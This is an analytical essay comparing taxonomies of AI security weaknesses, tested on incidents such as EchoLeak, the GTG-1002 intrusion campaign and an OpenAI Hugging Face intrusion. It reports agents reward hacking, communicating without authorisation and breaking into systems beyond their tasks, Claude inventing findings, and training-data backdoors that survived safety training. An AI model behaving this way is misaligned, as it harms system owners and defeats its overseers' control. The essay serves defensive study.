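The agents needed their ability to break into computers, which has both good and bad uses. But the people using it were OpenAI's own researchers, who were measuring it to decide on safeguards. Since every user already had a legitimate purpose, supposing that they all did changes nothing.

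The remaining factor is reward hacking, in which the agents pursued a passing score by means their developers didn't want. OpenAI found that this behaviour had become more common, and that training had reinforced it, during a run that contributed to the model most responsible. Reward hacking passes the removal test, because if the agents had reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped, the same capabilities and weak isolation would have led to no attack. Yet it fits none of the three classes. It didn't depend on an irrelevant change of wording, the connections gave the agents an opportunity but no reason to use it, and no person wanted the harm.

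Stretching one of the classes to cover this case would make it too broad for developers to use in deciding what to repair. If prompt-sensitivity meant any unwanted behaviour in response to a prompt, for instance, it would include almost everything a model does wrong. CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that OpenAI itself concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Alignment here means that a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

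Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks and joined in anyway, while others refused. The investigators don't claim to have a complete explanation. METR had to delegate much of its analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so.

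There were organisational failures as well. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. The company wasn't running its monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

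### Which classes were necessary

| Incident | Prompt-sensitivity | Architectural complexity | Dual-use | Necessary causes outside the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes | No | None identified |
| Cline | Yes, if the planted issue was the way in | Yes | No | The wrong token deleted |
| GTG-1002 | Doubtful | For the scale, though the attackers built the connections | Yes | None identified |
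| Hugging Face | Perhaps for the scale | Yes | No, although the agents needed the capability | Reward hacking, and probably the lack of monitoring |

The four cases were chosen because they are well documented and involve several classes, so they can't show how common each combination is. That choice also partly explains why architectural complexity appears in every row. Incidents usually get a technical investigation when a system has taken an action, such as sending data or publishing software, and systems need tools to take actions. Many people have used a chatbot to write a scam email, but those cases leave no comparable technical record.

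### When a gain in one class worsens another

An improvement to one part of a system often changes how people use the rest. Suppose an injected instruction succeeds 4% of the time against Maria's assistant and costs the company €1,000 when it does. The expected loss is €40 per attempt. The company then buys a better model, which follows only 2% of injected instructions but completes 95% of the tasks it attempts. If no other check stops the attack, the success rate falls to 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%. Because of this improvement, the company lets the assistant pay invoices, and a successful attack now costs €10,000. The expected loss per attempt rises to €190, even though attacks succeed less than half as often.

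Greater reliability can make misuse easier. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Training a model to make fewer such errors improves it for honest customers but also reduces that obstacle.

Isolating agents can also make misuse harder to detect. Dividing a task among agents with little access and little information is good practice against prompt injection, but GTG-1002's framework divided its work in a similar way, so no single Claude agent had enough context to recognise an intrusion. A provider that encourages such designs therefore needs some way to look at a user's activity as a whole.

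Teaching agents to work together seems to have contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work and share information through approved channels, and it believes the agents began communicating without authorisation because they generalised from that training.

Connecting groups of agents can also let an attack spread that would have died out in each group alone. Suppose an injected instruction has reached 100 mail assistants and 100 coding agents. On average, each mail assistant passes it on to 0.8 other mail assistants and 0.4 coding agents, and each coding agent passes it on to 0.7 other coding agents and 0.3 mail assistants. The next round then reaches 80 + 30 = 110 mail assistants and 40 + 70 = 110 coding agents, and both numbers keep growing by 10% each round. If the two groups couldn't exchange messages, the next round would reach only 80 mail assistants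 and 70 coding agents, and the attack would fade. In Matsuoka's example of this effect, the growth factor is 1.092 per round, and controls that isolate the agents and stop instructions from persisting reduce it to 0.381.

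## What the three classes leave out, compared with other taxonomies

Reward hacking was necessary to the Hugging Face incident, yet it belongs to none of the three classes. A single misfit doesn't discredit a taxonomy, but there may be others, and another way of dividing the field may handle them better. Four tests help to compare taxonomies:

1. The taxonomy divides its subject by one principle, such as the attacker's goal or the affected component.
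2. Its classes don't overlap, so each weakness belongs in only one.
3. The classes together cover the whole subject.
4. Knowing the class helps the person who has to act.

The second test applies to weaknesses rather than incidents. EchoLeak exploited two weaknesses. A model followed instructions in an email, and a program loaded external images. Each weakness belongs to only one class, so the incident is not evidence that the classes overlap.

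The three-part scheme passes the first test only loosely. Prompt-sensitivity and architectural complexity are weaknesses in a system's interface and structure, while dual-use is a property of what the system can do. The classes do share a principle if they are sorted by where someone would have to intervene, but their definitions don't mention it. The scheme does fairly well on overlap, though a few weaknesses are hard to place, such as Claude's acceptance of the false claim in the GTG-1002 campaign. It does worst on coverage.

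### How others divide the field

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy obtains restricted information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on how the system is used.

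| Taxonomy | Divides by | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Attacker's goal | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
| Alhajjar and colleagues (RAND) | Component | 31 classes, from training data to deployment interfaces |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Stage | Data collection, pre-training, post-training, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tools and agents, deployment and maintenance |
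| *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* | Layer of an agent | Perception, brain, action and interaction, with 13 types |
| OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications | No single principle | Ten risks |

Classifying attacks by goal produces a lot of overlap. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four goals because one technique can serve many ends. Another heading in their index, supply-chain attacks, describes how an attacker gets in rather than what they want. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) assign each of 40 attack techniques to one of 19 objectives, but they acknowledge that a technique often supports several.

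Classifying by component avoids this problem, because a flaw in the training data belongs to the same class whatever the attacker wants. It works less well for weaknesses that arise only when components interact. The office assistant's mailbox, file search and outgoing mail can each pass inspection, even though together they let a supplier steal a contract. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) partly deals with this by placing 11 types of attack on a diagram that also shows how data flows between the components.

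Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's eight stages aren't all successive. One request from Maria can pass through retrieval, prompting and tools within seconds. Their scheme combines a lifecycle with a list of the parts of a running system, as the title of their survey indicates. It is useful for separating problems that share a name. For example, "poisoning" can affect pre-training data, a shared folder, a tool's description or an assistant's memory, and each needs a different defence.

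The agent taxonomy is unusual in reporting a direct test of whether people can apply it consistently. A second reviewer independently classified 15 of the 85 papers and agreed with the first on 94% of the classifications by type of vulnerability. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

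The reviewers' κ of 0.88 is good for a small sample, and it implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the papers. But they recorded only the primary vulnerability in each paper, so they could have agreed on it even if many papers fitted several types. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on the three-part scheme.

OWASP's Top 10 mixes causes, such as prompt injection, with consequences, such as misinformation. It is a list of priorities, so its entries can overlap. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* does carefully distinguish improper output handling, in which software passes a model's output to another component without checking it, from overreliance, in which people trust the output too much. *AI Security Overview*, from the separate OWASP AI Exchange project, groups threats by whether they come through the model's input, arise during development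 or affect the system at runtime.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scheme at Microsoft is a form for describing cases rather than a set of classes. Testers record the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, and a case can have several weaknesses and impacts. The actor can be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Microsoft's form and the three-part scheme both cover the summary that left out the termination clause when Maria's colleague asked for the gist. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy does not, because it excludes failures without an attacker.

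### Where NIST's and RAND's entries would go

The table places the main entries from the two taxonomies in the three classes.

| Entry | Source | Place in the three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Vassilev and colleagues | Prompt-sensitivity |
| Indirect prompt injection | Vassilev and colleagues | Prompt-sensitivity |
| Compromising connected resources | Vassilev and colleagues | Architectural complexity |
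| Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning it | Vassilev and colleagues | None; dual-use is closest |
| Poisoning of training data or models | Vassilev and colleagues | None |
| Extraction of training data | Vassilev and colleagues | None |
| Extraction of the model | Vassilev and colleagues | None |
| Increased computation | Vassilev and colleagues | None |
| Training data | Alhajjar and colleagues | None |
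| Context window and prompt boundaries | Alhajjar and colleagues | Prompt-sensitivity |
| Retrieval | Alhajjar and colleagues | Architectural complexity for access rights, prompt-sensitivity for injected text |

Half the NIST entries in the table fit none of the three classes, and no entry from NIST or OWASP fits squarely under dual-use. NIST's misuse category requires the attacker to circumvent a technical restriction, so a fraudster who asks for a persuasive letter and gets one hasn't carried out an attack. OWASP's ten risks don't include this case either. Chang and colleagues find that OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, don't cover content safety, and that NIST's taxonomy covers it only partly. Their comparison gives Cisco's own framework full marks on every dimension, so it is best read as a vendor's assessment, but the contents of the other schemes support its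 finding on this point.

Dual-use is therefore the three-part scheme's most distinctive class, although whether it counts as a vulnerability at all is disputed.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant material in a model's training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe one practical way to do this. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace their content. Developers who later download the dataset collect the attacker's text. A publisher can prevent this by supplying a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if the content changes, so developers can check what they downloaded.

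This doesn't help if the text was malicious when the publisher first recorded it, and finding such text is very hard. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiently training a model with 520 billion parameters may take 11 trillion tokens. Reading that many at 1,000 tokens a minute, without a break, would take about 21,000 years. The attacker may need to control only a relatively small portion of the training data.

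Poisoning can create a backdoor, which makes the model behave differently when a certain word or phrase appears. It might drop its refusals, for example, or recommend insecure code. This fits the definition of prompt-sensitivity, because the phrase should make no difference. But ordinary tests for prompt-sensitivity would almost certainly miss it, since a tester who tries 300 paraphrases has little chance of including a phrase that the attacker chose to be rare. The usual remedy for prompt-sensitivity, further safety training, may also fail. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived it.

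Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that training data carries the greatest overall risk of the components they examined. Weaknesses learned in training persist and spread to every product that uses the model. If they are right, the three-part scheme leaves out the component that carries the most risk.

Alhajjar and colleagues based their ranking on an analysis of how systems work, not on a count of incidents. None of the four incidents in the previous section began with poisoned training data, but this is weak evidence against the ranking, because a well-made backdoor may go unnoticed for years, while a published package or a break-in leaves traces. The gap is also somewhat smaller than the headline suggests, because Alhajjar and colleagues locate the highest threats in context windows and retrieval systems as well as in training data, and the three classes cover the first two fairly well.

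A developer who trains models would be unwise to use a scheme that has no place for training data. The omission matters less to Maria's company, which can't inspect the data behind the model it rents and can only choose a supplier, limit what the model may do and watch how it behaves.

### Private data, stolen models and exhausted resources

Private information can leak from different parts of a system, and only some of these leaks fit the three classes. If the file search shows Maria a document she has no right to read, the leak falls under architectural complexity, but that class doesn't cover a model repeating a passage it memorised in training, because no connection or permission is at fault. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving models one sentence and letting them continue, and that larger models are more likely to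 reproduce text exactly. Other attacks, called membership inference, only establish whether a particular record was in the training data, but that is harmful in itself if the data came from a clinic.

The most rigorous remedy, differential privacy, adds carefully measured randomness to a calculation on the data, such as the training of a model. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S, it guarantees that

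P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. Small values of ε reduce accuracy, so people often choose large ones. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, which allows a factor of roughly 300 million. The real protection may be much better than this worst case, but the formula doesn't guarantee it when ε is this large. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend testing as well, such as by planting artificial records and checking whether the model reveals them.

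The model itself can also be stolen. An attacker can send it carefully chosen queries and reconstruct it from the answers. Researchers have used this method on commercial language models, but recovered only the size of their internal representations and one layer of weights. An attacker can also break in and take the weights. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises an earlier RAND report that identified 38 ways of doing this, in nine categories.

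There is some disagreement about whether such theft belongs in a taxonomy of AI weaknesses. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* leaves out models stolen through flaws in network devices, on the grounds that conventional security should already deal with those flaws. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the theft has consequences specific to AI. RAND warned that stolen weights would give an attacker an almost unrestrained ability to abuse them. The thief can run the model privately, with no provider to check identities, monitor requests or close accounts. Theft therefore disables most defences against dual-use, although it isn't itself a case of dual-use.

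The simplest omission is resource exhaustion, in which an attacker floods a system with long prompts or provokes it into expensive loops of tool calls until other users can't get an answer or the operator can't afford the bill. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the second outcome "denial-of-wallet". Suppose an ordinary email costs Maria's company €0.01 to process and one with an enormous attachment costs €2. A stranger who sends 5,000 emails with such attachments runs up a bill of €10,000, even if the model processes every email correctly and never misuses a tool. Limits on size and spending would prevent most of this. Architectural complexity could cover a runaway loop among several agents, but not a flood of long prompts to a plain chatbot.

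Poisoning, memorised data and theft all concern how a developer makes and stores the model, before any user writes a prompt. A fourth class for these problems would cover most of what the three classes leave out, but resource exhaustion, reward hacking and factual errors would still not fit in any class.

### What the registers of flaws record

Public registers of software flaws are another comparison, because they affect which problems get tracked and repaired. A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, such as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A CWE entry describes a type of weakness, which a CVE record can cite as the cause. The non-profit MITRE maintains the CWE list.

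MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers prompt injection, and MITRE allows people to cite it for real vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public database of flaws, lists 19 vulnerabilities that cite it. In one, from August 2026, an injected instruction could bypass the consent step that a tool in Amazon's Strands Agents requires before running a command.

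The definition treats a model's failure to tell developers' instructions from users' input as a fault in how the product constructs its prompts. This somewhat understates the model's role. If David C is right that language models inherently don't make this distinction, no way of constructing the prompt will fully fix the problem. But a register of product flaws needs to identify something the product's maker can change, and often the maker can change something. Eclipse Theia, a tool for programmers, used to load prompt files automatically from any project its user opened, and GCVE records that such files could override the agent's system prompt. Theia's developers could stop trusting those files without changing the model.

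Ordinary sensitivity to wording has no comparable entry. CWE-1434 comes closest, but it covers products whose model settings produce too many errors, rather than cases where a model leaves out a clause because the user wrote "gist" in the prompt.

For architectural complexity, the most relevant AI-specific entry is MITRE's *CWE-1426*, which covers products that fail to check a generative model's output properly. MITRE discourages citing it for real vulnerabilities, and GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three vulnerabilities that cite it. Older entries for excessive permissions or unchecked input probably describe most such flaws more precisely. The recommended mitigations, which Mondoo reproduces, include running the model's output in an environment without privileges, which is an architectural fix even though the entry's title is about output.

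The boundary between the two entries is at least as unclear as the boundaries between the three classes. GCVE files prompt-injection vulnerabilities under both. CWE-1427 includes one in GitLab that could let an attacker obtain the contents of a private issue. CWE-1426 includes one in Mattermost, a workplace chat program, that could let an attacker obtain data from servers the victim could reach.

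Dual-use has no obvious place in either register. A CVE record lists a product and usually the affected versions, but when a model writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster, no version of it is faulty.

Very few records of AI-related flaws cite either entry. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, or 4.42% of all records that year. The two entries together have 22 records. The comparison is rough because Trend Micro sells security products and chose its own definition of "AI-related", and because both entries are fairly new. It still suggests that most recorded flaws in AI products are ordinary software faults, or at least that people file them as such. Alhajjar and colleagues want clear criteria for how AI-specific weaknesses should enter these registers.

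Vendors' reporting rules also limit what enters the record. Piao and colleagues class 39% of the 264 vendors they examined as restrictive, meaning that these vendors reject reports about AI or offer no channel for them. They also found that vendors, like academic researchers, tend to concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most public incidents concern unsafe content. Someone who finds that an assistant writes scam letters on request may therefore have nowhere to report it. There are exceptions, such as the reward programme under which outsiders tried to jailbreak Anthropic's classifiers.

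### Remedies and responsible parties

The strongest argument for the three-part scheme rests on the fourth test. Each class suggests a remedy and who can apply it: the model's developer for prompt-sensitivity, the people who build or run the system for architectural complexity, and whoever grants access for dual-use. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application, so it is very useful to know which one to approach. A label like "integrity violation" doesn't include that information.

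The three-part scheme handles the Mattermost flaw well. The plugin didn't restrict which addresses the model could contact, and an injected instruction exploited this. The missing restriction falls under architectural complexity, so the report should go to Mattermost, which can add the restriction. The model also followed the injected instruction, which falls under prompt-sensitivity. The model's developer can make such an attack less likely but probably can't rule it out. Nothing suggests dual-use, since the victim was using the plugin for its intended purpose. This classification agrees with the official description, which attributes the flaw to the missing restriction.

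Suppose Maria's company downloads a free coding model that writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain harmless phrase. The phrase should make no difference, so under the three-part scheme this is prompt-sensitivity, and the company should turn to whoever can train the model further. If the cause is a backdoor, more training may not remove it. The company needs to find out who published the model and what happened to it before publication, and then probably replace it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's scheme would be more useful here because it has a stage for packaging and supply chain, and its defences include signed files. The three-part scheme gives good guidance when the cause lies in how a system runs, but it can mislead when the cause lies in how the model was made.

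### A comparison on a working system

Taxonomies also shape what people look for when they design a system. In threat modelling, engineers diagram a system and use a catalogue of threats to work out what could go wrong with each part. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared three threat-modelling methods. They searched the literature in June 2025, reduced 337 candidate papers to eight, and chose the three methods best suited to generative AI.

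They applied all three methods to one small company's system, which reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows, and it uses language models from an outside provider. They then checked which of OWASP's ten risks they had found with each method. The last column, added here, shows where each risk would go in the three-part scheme.

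| OWASP risk | Methods that found it | Place in the three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2 of 3 | Prompt-sensitivity |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 of 3 | Depends on where the information is |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | Partly architectural complexity |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 of 3 | None for training data |
| Improper output handling | None | Architectural complexity |
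| Excessive agency | None | Architectural complexity |
| System prompt leakage | None | Prompt-sensitivity at most |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Architectural complexity |
| Misinformation | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 of 3 | None |

The methods found poisoning and resource exhaustion, which the three classes largely omit, but missed excessive agency and unchecked output, which clearly fall under architectural complexity. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues use "poisoning" broadly, to include manipulated data that enters a running system, such as a doctored email. Even so, the three classes would complement these methods well but would be a poor replacement for them.

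The methods probably miss these risks partly because they examine a system by its assets, such as data, models and inputs, while excessive agency depends on what the whole system may do with a model's output. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also attribute the gaps to the need for broader reasoning about the architecture, the supply chain and the people involved.

One system is a narrow basis for comparing methods. The researchers also decided for themselves which threats matched which OWASP risks, though they left out doubtful matches. They surveyed seven of the company's developers, who had read a report on the results but hadn't used the methods. The developers preferred the only method with its own software tool. They rated all three methods lowest on threats that involve human behaviour, such as trusting a model's output too readily. To adopt any of the methods, they wanted checklists, short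 training sessions and a link to the system they already use to track their work.
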